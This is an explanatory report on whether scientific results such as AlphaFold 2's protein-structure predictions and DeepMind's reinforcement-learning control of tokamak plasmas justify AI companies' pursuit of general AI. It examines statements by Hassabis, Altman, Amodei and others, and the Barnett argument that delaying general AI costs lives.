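# Scientific breakthroughs as a justification for building general AI

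## Narrow AI, general AI and the scientific results at issue

Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build artificial general intelligence, and they give science as one of their main reasons. They cite a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, another that controls the hot gas inside a fusion experiment, and cures for disease that they expect to follow. Their critics mostly accept the results but argue that the success of programs that each do one thing is no reason to build a system that does everything. Much of the dispute concerns a few terms and two pieces of research, both largely the work of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

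Narrow AI is built and trained for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. A general-purpose model can be used for many tasks without being rebuilt. Most, such as Google's Gemini, are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies that promise AGI don't all define it the same way. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

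Whether an AI system is narrow or general depends on what it can do, whatever technique it uses. DeepMind's protein-structure program, AlphaFold 2, uses a transformer, the same family of neural network as large language models, but it cannot write a sentence or plan an experiment.

Legitimacy is a term from the study of organisations. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined it in 1995 as a general belief that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or fitting by the norms and values of its society. Because legitimacy is a belief, a company can have it without earning it, and a scientific prize can add to it even if the prize has no bearing on the company's next project.

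### The science justification

The science justification is the argument that scientific and medical benefits are a sufficient reason to build general AI. Few people spell it out in full, but it has this shape:

1. An AI system has solved a hard scientific problem.
2. AI therefore brings large benefits to science, medicine and society.
3. General AI will bring larger benefits still.
4. So companies are right to build general AI, and the public should allow, fund and trust them to do it.

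Premise 1 is a matter of record, and many opponents accept it without reservation. Premise 2 requires more than a solved problem, because somebody still has to turn the solution into a treatment or a power station. Premise 3 requires a reason to think that the success of a specialised system is good evidence about a general one. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion at 4 does not follow until someone has weighed the benefits of general AI against its risks and against what narrower systems could deliver instead.

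### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for finding that the sequence of amino acids basically fixes the shape, so a good enough method could work out the shape from the sequence. Trying every shape is not feasible, because a chain of only 100 amino acids has on the order of 10^47 possible shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background to that year's chemistry prize. Experiments can determine a protein's structure, but a single structure takes months to years of effort, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues' *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Biologists had identified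 over 200 million protein sequences but determined only about 200,000 structures.

AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of one protein, searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up. Biologists were already using such alignments to infer which amino acids touch in the folded protein. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one tends to go along with a compensating mutation in the other, because a change on one side alone would spoil the fit. Positions that change together over evolution are therefore probably close together in space. The program can also use the structures of a few close relatives if experimenters have already solved them.

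The first half of the network, the Evoformer, keeps two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other describes how each pair of amino acids in the protein relates. Forty-eight successive blocks update each table from the other, using some geometry that the designers built in. Distances in real space obey the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C), so the network revises its entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair forms with a third amino acid. The second half, the structure module, treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move independently of the others. All of them start at the same point, and the module shifts and turns them to form a structure. The program then feeds its result back to the beginning and repeats the whole process several times.

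AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's non-hydrogen atoms and gives each amino acid a confidence score, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is. The score is informative but far from perfect. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and true accuracy.

The network learned all this from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they have solved. DeepMind used structures released up to the end of April 2018, and training took about eleven days on 128 of Google's AI processor cores. To enlarge the training set, the team used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences. It then trained the final version on a mixture of those predictions and the archive's real structures.

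### The CASP14 result and the database

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has tested such programs blind every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published. The main score is roughly the percentage of the chain's central carbon atoms that a prediction places close to their true positions, averaged over several distance cutoffs from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). On the hardest targets, the best average score stayed below 40 until 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached about 60. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached about 90, which specialists generally regard as equal to experiment, since experiments also have errors.

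The median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. CASP14 covered only 87 protein domains, so a second result from Jumper and colleagues may be more informative. On 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, which is larger than in the contest but still about the width of a carbon atom.

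DeepMind then used the program to predict the structures of almost all human proteins, and published the predictions in a free database in July 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that decades of experiments had determined structures for 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. DeepMind later extended the database to more than 200 million sequences, which is most of the sequences in UniProt, the main public catalogue.

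### What AlphaFold 2 leaves out

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's finished shape but not how the protein folds into it, which the Nobel committee treats as a separate and very large subject. It also does not show how a protein moves, though many proteins change shape as they work. The molecular scientist John Trant objects that a single static structure is no basis for designing a drug, and that users cannot trace how AlphaFold reached its answer and check the steps. His critique is quoted in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's *What Was AlphaFold?*, a newsletter by American academics hostile to the AI industry.

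The output lists only the atoms of the protein itself, so it omits any metal ion or drug molecule sitting inside the protein, even when the program has predicted the surrounding pocket correctly. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 evolutionarily related sequences. The program is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends on contact with other, different proteins, a weakness DeepMind set out to fix in later versions. Jumper and colleagues reported these last two limits themselves. A doctor also cannot tell from a structure, however accurate, whether blocking that protein would help a patient.

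### Measured effects on laboratory practice

More than two million people in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to the Nobel committee. Use is a weak measure of benefit. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) looked for a better one by comparing proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the rest, so the program has drawn scientists towards neglected parts of biology. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, which suggests that prediction has not replaced experiment.

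Experimenters did change how they work, according to details the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project draws from the same study. Molecular replacement, a common laboratory method, needs a guessed structure to start from, and about 12% of the researchers who use it now start from an AlphaFold prediction. Laboratory researchers now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. Asked whether they trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation, 29% of structural biologists said never, 42% said usually not, and only 6% said always or most of the time.

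That describes a good tool used by people who check its work. Hill and Stein found no shift so far in early-stage drug development. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found a different benefit, to researchers at lower-ranked universities, measured by those researchers' share of papers in top journals. This field of study is new, though, and Innovation Growth Lab (2025) judged that robust evidence of AI's systemic effects on science is limited. AlphaFold 2 satisfies premise 1 about as well as anything could. On premise 2, the best-measured gain is a change in what basic researchers study.

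### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design" (*They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures*, 2024). The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team with him, "for protein structure prediction". The committee saw the two achievements as opposites. Hassabis and Jumper went from sequence to structure, while Baker starts with a structure nobody has seen and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. His breakthrough came in 2003 with Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids unlike any in nature. Baker's group designed it with Rosetta, a program that assembles short fragments of known structures and ranks the candidates by their energy.

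Only half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was for AI work, though people often call it a Nobel Prize for AI. Baker won the other half for design work that did not use machine learning, as Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* pointed out at the time. The committee called AlphaFold 2 "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". It also wrote that none of this progress would have been possible without the structural biologists, some of them Nobel laureates, who filled the Protein Data Bank over several decades.

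The award set off an argument about whether the Academy had honoured chemistry or computing. The physics prize had gone a day earlier to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks, and some physicists were already complaining that this was computer science. Philip Ball set out two objections to the chemistry prize in The New World's *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024?* (2024). The weaker objection is that proteins belong to biology. Ball replied that chemistry and biology now overlap so much that the complaint means little. The deeper objection is that AlphaFold involves no thinking like a chemist, only a great deal of computing power. He replied that the tool also lets chemists design new molecules, and that making new molecules is the essence of chemistry.

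The committee thought the program had probably learned something equivalent to the physical forces between atoms, rather than merely matching patterns, because a typical protein has astronomically more possible shapes than the Protein Data Bank has arrangements of atoms to copy from. This explanation is an inference from how well the program performs.

A remark by David Jones matters more to the science justification than the question of labels. Jones, a bioinformatician at University College London who worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, told Scientific American that he saw no radical change in the underlying science, and that the advance lay in how seamlessly the team had combined existing ideas. Jumper's account is similar. He denied that the team had simply "pressed the AI button" and described a long search for ways to build what biologists knew about proteins into the network.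 Both describe a system that experts spent years shaping by hand to fit one problem, and this is the kind of work the Academy rewarded, apart from the physics prize.

DeepMind has since moved away from this way of working. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other groups over the previous year, nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company, and Jumper had announced that he was going to a rival, Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science programme, said that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project one clear scientific goal, and that this had changed. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, DeepMind now emphasises Gemini-driven systems that help scientists and will eventually automate parts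 of research. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, presented this as the end of the project. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, wrote more calmly about a week later that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already carrying the work forward. The reorganisation is a bet on premise 3 rather than a judgement on the narrow program.

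### Shaping a fusion plasma

Some of the reassigned staff went to DeepMind's work on nuclear fusion, the companies' other favourite example. Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold the fuel away from the walls. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. The plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat and where its exhaust goes, so physicists want to try many shapes. For instance, a tall, stretched plasma keeps its heat better but is prone to shifting up or down within milliseconds.

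Engineers normally calculate the currents for a tokamak's magnetic coils in advance and add separate feedback loops for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced all of this with one small neural network. They tested it on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Lausanne, Switzerland, with a chamber 1.5 metres high.

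The researchers first set targets for the plasma's shape, current and position, all of which could change over time. At every time step, a formula called the reward function converted the distance from these targets into a number between 0 and 1.

Training then took place entirely in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. Formally, it looks for the rule of behaviour that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here the actions were voltages on the coils. A second, larger network learned to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, and its estimates guided the training of the small one. Up to 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. Nobody knows a real plasma's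 pressure or electrical resistance exactly, so the researchers varied these at random from run to run. They also ended a run, with a heavy penalty, whenever the program exceeded the machine's limits or entered conditions that the simulator represents badly.

Then they loaded the small network onto the real machine with no further tuning. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after less than a tenth of a second. The network then read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages on all 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

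In the basic test, which lasted about a second, the network kept the plasma's outline within 0.75 centimetres of its target on average (as a root mean square), where the team had aimed for 2. It also held four other kinds of plasma: a strongly elongated one, one shaped like that planned for the international reactor ITER, a "negative triangularity" plasma (shaped like a backwards D) and a "snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points on the wall. Finally, it kept two separate droplets of plasma in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues conceded that existing methods could probably have stabilised the droplets too, with a great deal of engineering. Their method made designing controllers faster and more flexible.

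In a follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, the same team (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) wrote that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional control: imprecise plasma shapes, errors that never quite settled to zero, and long training times. They improved shape accuracy by up to 65% by redesigning the reward and giving the network its accumulated error as an input. They also cut training time to a third or less by splitting long experiments into chunks and starting from controllers already trained on a similar task. These figures come from simulation, and experiments on TCV confirmed them.

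Other groups have since adopted the idea or tried to improve on it. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for magnetic control of DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, and their best controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target. An earlier controller from the same project let the plasma's edge drift significantly closer to the wall when run at a higher heating power than its reference case.

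In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) also worked on TCV but gave AI a smaller role. Their network learned which coil currents produce which plasma shape from up to 2.2 million solved examples rather than by trial and error. It passes those currents as targets to conventional controllers, which keep the plasma stable, so the network does not control the hardware directly. The group worries that pure reinforcement learning may not transfer reliably from simulator to machine and may not work well with the systems that protect the machine from damage.

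Wang and colleagues' controller held one standard shape to about 7 millimetres. The 2022 result was similar, but the two are hard to compare because the shapes differed and physicists can reconstruct a plasma's edge only to about a centimetre. The clearer gain was in training, which took about six hours on a single graphics processor and produced a network that handled a range of shapes, though it showed that range only in simulation. On one asymmetric shape, a classical controller still did better. In another test, the machine's protection system misclassified a planned early shutdown as an accident, and its intervention wrecked the plasma. The researchers suggest that faster physics solvers might one day make the neural network unnecessary.

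All of this work concerns one task, and the simulator used in 2022 did not model how heat moves through the plasma. A working reactor also has to avoid the instabilities that tear a plasma's magnetic structure apart. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses that as a separate problem. The reactor also has to shut down without damage, which is the subject of *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025). Beyond plasma control, a power plant must heat its fuel, breed more of it, have walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and produce more electricity than it consumes. TCV generates no electricity, but DeepMind now has a partner that hopes to, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. In a power plant, however, the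 neutrons would probably destroy many of the sensors inside the vessel that conventional magnetic control relies on.

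## The companies' case: science as the reason to build general AI

Companies that cite science as a reason to build AGI make one or more of three claims: that AI has already helped science, that more capable AI will help it more, and that the benefit outweighs the dangers the same companies describe. Company statements can easily shift from one claim to another, so their exact wording and what the company wanted at the time both matter.

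### Google DeepMind

On the day of the chemistry prize, Google DeepMind published a statement, *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), that described AlphaFold as "proof-of-concept" for the use of AI in scientific research. DeepMind expected more breakthroughs as scientists took up AI for simulation, drug design and other work, and it did not mention general AI. Hassabis hoped people would look back on AlphaFold as "the first proof point" of AI's potential to speed up discovery. Jumper called it a "key demonstration" that AI will make science faster and eventually help to develop treatments. Someone who wanted more programs like AlphaFold but no AGI could agree with all of these claims.

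Hassabis made the argument for general systems in an April 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. He began with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not play tic-tac-toe, because it only carried out instructions that grandmasters and programmers had worked out. Hassabis decided that proper AI would have to learn for itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go from human games and then went beyond them. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move that any Go teacher would have called bad, but that decided the game a hundred or more moves later. Hassabis took this as the signal that learning systems were ready for scientific problems such as protein structure.

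AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started from random play and learned without human games. It surpassed the best human players in about 17 rounds of training on games against itself. Hassabis now wants to combine AlphaZero's kind of search with general-purpose models like Gemini and apply the result to materials, chips and quantum computers.

On this account, AlphaFold is one result of a long effort to build learning methods that carry over from one problem to the next. This is a much better argument for building AGI than AlphaFold's success alone. AlphaFold 2 is an awkward example of this effort, though, because it relied on what human experts knew, while AlphaZero succeeded by discarding such knowledge.

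Hassabis was fairly careful about medicine. He repeated a drug company scientist's remark that almost every new drug will probably have used AlphaFold at some stage. But he also told Abram that a protein's structure is only a small part of drug discovery, that a drug takes about ten years to develop, and that only about 10% get through all the clinical stages. Abram said she had found it hard to identify a drug whose development AlphaFold had speeded up, and asked for his favourite example. He chose the nuclear pore complex, the gateway into a cell's nucleus. Researchers had worked out its structure with AlphaFold's help. He agreed that this was mostly a result in fundamental biology.

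Hassabis expects the drugs to come from Isomorphic Labs, the company he spun out of DeepMind in 2021, which has 18 or 19 drug programmes. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, and $5 billion in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). When Fortune asked him about the $2.1 billion, Hassabis said the obvious near-term need was more computing, though not as much as an AGI laboratory needs. So the money he raises specifically for cures goes to a company with more modest needs than the AGI project.

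### OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has cited curing cancer as a possible benefit of its work since at least May 2023. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company was working towards tools that might one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that its existing systems could not do this.

The best-known version is from September 2025, when Altman wrote in his blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman hedged the claim with "maybe" and, in the previous sentence, made it conditional on AI staying on the path OpenAI expects. He gave no reason why curing cancer should take ten gigawatts rather than one or a hundred, and in the next sentence he wrote that the same ten gigawatts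 might provide a tutor for every student on earth. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, however, OpenAI later described ten gigawatts as its initial goal for building data centres.

Altman argued in the post that with too little computing, somebody will have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted to build a factory producing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He finished by promising news about financing and calling more computing "the literal key to increasing revenue". The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* connected the post with a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI by the chipmaker Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, speaking about data centres in Texas that same week, gave a more ordinary reason, a tenfold rise in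 the use of ChatGPT over 18 months.

OpenAI has also made its case for infrastructure without mentioning disease. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, relied on falling prices, rising use and revenue. Science appears there only in a list of things customers want done, alongside resolving a support issue and reviewing a contract. OpenAI is not planning its construction around a cure for cancer, and its document on new data centre sites gives the reason simply as growing demand.

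Microsoft gives science more weight than Meta does. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 and named medical diagnosis and clean energy among its aims. He called the goal "humanist superintelligence" and described systems that work within limits and tend towards particular domains, which are narrower than one system that does everything. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hardly used science to make the case for "personal superintelligence" in his July 2025 letter. He expected the more meaningful change to come from giving everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals.

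### Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives the fullest version of the scientific case. Amodei trained in biology and neuroscience and is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the essay is guesswork, as he wrote himself, but the section on biology makes an argument whose steps a reader can check.

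Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead uses "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory robots, and it can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at about 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this report's definitions, it is at least AGI and arguably superintelligence.

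Amodei then asks how much all that intelligence would help, and borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, and he lists five things that could:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
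- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, habits and governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

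He expects these limits to be strict at first and then to loosen, because intelligence can also be used to find ways around all of them except physical laws. For instance, a new test on cells might replace a slow test on animals.

In biology, Amodei envisages AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them run and invents new methods of measurement, as well as analysing data. He thinks sceptics go wrong by picturing only a tool for data analysis, which is no use when the data are bad. New methods are important to his argument because he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology.

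If that is right, the next question is whether more intelligence would produce more such discoveries. Amodei gives several reasons to think it would. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive equipment. Many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects have often been small and badly funded. Most discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. Amodei cites AlphaFold as "a proof of principle", but concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

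From this he guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Five to ten years at that rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments must follow others and each takes time.

Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem the obvious obstacle to his schedule, are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge study to show the effect, while a drug with a large effect would need a much smaller one. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. He believes his schedule holds with about a year per drug, many drugs in testing at once and only a few attempts needed for each.

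Amodei expects the end of most infectious disease, most cancer and most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He warns that this list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. The cancer figure, for example, is loose. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by about 87% in a century, so even the compressed century would fall short of his figure unless progress also improved on the trend.

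His argument depends almost entirely on the claim that talent is what limits big discoveries. He supports this with examples of successes, which are a biased sample because historians rarely record the clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. Still, he states his assumptions openly, so a critic can identify exactly which step to reject.

### The same system brings the benefits and the risks

"Machines of Loving Grace" is less of an argument for building powerful AI than people take it for. Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right" and sets the question of risk aside. He also thinks market forces make the technology's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. He says this is why he and Anthropic talk mostly about risks, which people can still change. On this view, nobody has to decide whether cures are worth the danger,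 because the technology is coming anyway and the useful work is making it safe.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses the dangers at length, Amodei repeated his earlier definition of powerful AI and wrote that this level of AI worried him. The dangers, which include biological weapons, therefore come from the same kind of AI as the cures, so it is hard to count the benefits of general AI without also counting its risks. AlphaFold is different because it can't take the actions that most of Amodei's hopes and many of his fears depend on.

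Hassabis has come closer than any other head of a leading laboratory to saying the trade was unnecessary. In a 2025 Guardian interview, reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025), he said of AI that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more things like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". When Abram read the remark back to him the following year, he stood by it and elaborated. Ideally, he said, the best scientists would have built AGI together, in an effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. That might have taken a decade or two longer, but specialised systems using some of the same methods could meanwhile have produced cures, new materials and new sources of energy.

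Language turned out to be easier for machines than he had expected, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT the companies fell into what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race", compounded by rivalry between the United States and China. He sees advantages in this: progress is faster, the public can try systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, people have time to get used to the technology, and millions of users find faults that in-house testers miss. But according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he told an audience at Stanford that he fears a "race to the bottom" among the laboratories and wants regulation quick enough to keep up.

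Hassabis still wants AGI, and he describes himself as a pragmatist who has to deal with the world as it is. But his preference for a slower path removes one reason for hurrying. If narrow systems could have delivered cures during an extra decade or two of careful work, the promise of cures does not explain the present pace, which he attributes to competition.

### Asking for faster drug approval

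If AI does produce far more candidate drugs, they will need testing, and Amodei has asked governments to prepare. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. According to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), he wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and similar agencies to set standards now for accepting computer simulations, synthetic control arms and AI-validated biomarkers as evidence. A synthetic control arm is a comparison group assembled from existing data that replaces some or all of the patients who would otherwise get a placebo or the usual treatment. A biomarker is a measurable sign, such as a substance in the blood, that can stand in for a slower outcome such as survival.

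A synthetic control arm reduces the number of patients a trial must recruit, but doctors still have to follow the treated patients for as long as the disease requires. A reliable biomarker could shorten that follow-up, but researchers would first have to show that it predicts patients' outcomes, which may take years. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might come down to one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier.

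In the same essay, Amodei asked for stricter rules for his own industry, along with quicker regulatory review of drugs that AI helps to design. He proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful AI models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. So, at least in that essay, he does not use the promise of medicine to argue for light regulation of AI.

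### "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer"

By the summer of 2026 critics were blaming Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. He answered on 15 August in a post on X, part of which Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the public's negative view is a big problem, but that it comes from a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, which a cheerful marketing campaign would not fix. Saying that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring, and most people think it is deceptive", he wrote, and only actually curing cancer would work. He said that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

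That admission is unusually blunt, given how much Amodei has to gain from the promise. It is also consistent with his 2024 essay, in which he worried that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up the benefits. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he mentioned "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine, and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. Anthropic was already seeking investors for a share sale, and *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (Semafor, 2026) put its second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion.

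Less than three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic released a video for those investors. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the video that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This is a stronger claim than in the 2024 essay, which counted its years from the arrival of powerful AI, allowed that some rare cancers might persist and warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. The sentence he gave investors omits all three reservations and is qualified only by "I think".

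Elsewhere in the video, Amodei did add a condition. He said that an "age of miracles" would come "if we do this right", and that the company that handles the risks properly will have "the license to operate that society trusts". Anthropic's seven co-founders were also more guarded in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" the major diseases.

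Amodei evidently believes the forecast, which he has made in public since 2024, and investors have good reason to ask what a company's founders expect. But the video is hard to reconcile with his vow in August. He had just told the public that the promise sounded deceptive until someone delivered on it, and Anthropic then used that promise to help sell shares. The letter's evidence of what Anthropic's models already do in medicine is more modest. According to Constantin, the founders wrote that the company's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes".

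## The case that cures need general AI, and that delay costs lives

Amodei expects AI to transform medicine by doing the work of biologists. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a broader argument. It argues that medicine's biggest obstacle is the small size of the world economy, so AI that can do most jobs would improve health more than AI built for medicine. Unlike the companies' case, this argument does not rely on AlphaFold.

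### Medicine and the size of the economy

The main example offered for this argument is the MRI scanner. Nobody could have built one in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. The magnet's superconducting coils need liquid helium to cool them almost to absolute zero, and reliable plants for liquefying helium did not exist until the middle of the century. The scanner also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were primitive before the 1940s, and a fast computer to turn the signals into a picture. Computers that fast were not affordable until the 1970s.

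Penicillin is their other example. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it had little practical use until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. Engineers borrowed methods that industry had developed for explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

Barnett and colleagues expect that treatments that might extend life past 120, such as molecular machines that repair cells or the regrowth of whole tissues, would need materials and factories that don't exist yet, and a huge workforce of engineers, inspectors, administrators and builders. They argue that AI could supply the workforce because it "scales like capital, yet functions like labor." A company can manufacture more chips, and each chip can do a worker's job. They accept that AI must also do medical research, but think research alone would not be enough.

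The examples show that a treatment can depend on industries outside medicine, but they are weaker evidence that the whole economy has to grow. MRI needed helium plants and penicillin needed fermentation tanks, and a government that knew this could have paid for them directly. In 1925, nobody knew that medicine would need helium plants, which is a decent argument for broad growth. But the essay doesn't estimate how much of the past improvement in health came from growth and how much from medical research. Living past 120 is also a much more distant goal than the cancer cures that AI companies usually promise, and drug companies already have factories that can make many kinds of cancer drug.

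Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, sells simulated workplaces to AI laboratories. Models practise tasks in them, such as debugging an application, and receive grades that serve as rewards in training. The company's long-term goal is to make it possible to automate all valuable work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called the potential market "absurdly large" and put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. All three came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Fortune reported that the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor.

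The medical essay ends by recruiting software engineers. That commercial interest doesn't refute its argument, but the essay says automated software engineering isn't expected to produce medical breakthroughs directly. It is expected to improve digital infrastructure, which would support new industries, which would in turn support new medicine. The essay argues only briefly for each link in this long chain.

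### What a year's delay costs

Barnett (2026) argued that if general AI would save lives, slowing it down costs lives. His post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. One reader, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up biological tools like AlphaFold while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general digital agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He wrote that people fear such agents for the same reason that the agents would speed up technology: "Their utility is precisely what makes them risky."

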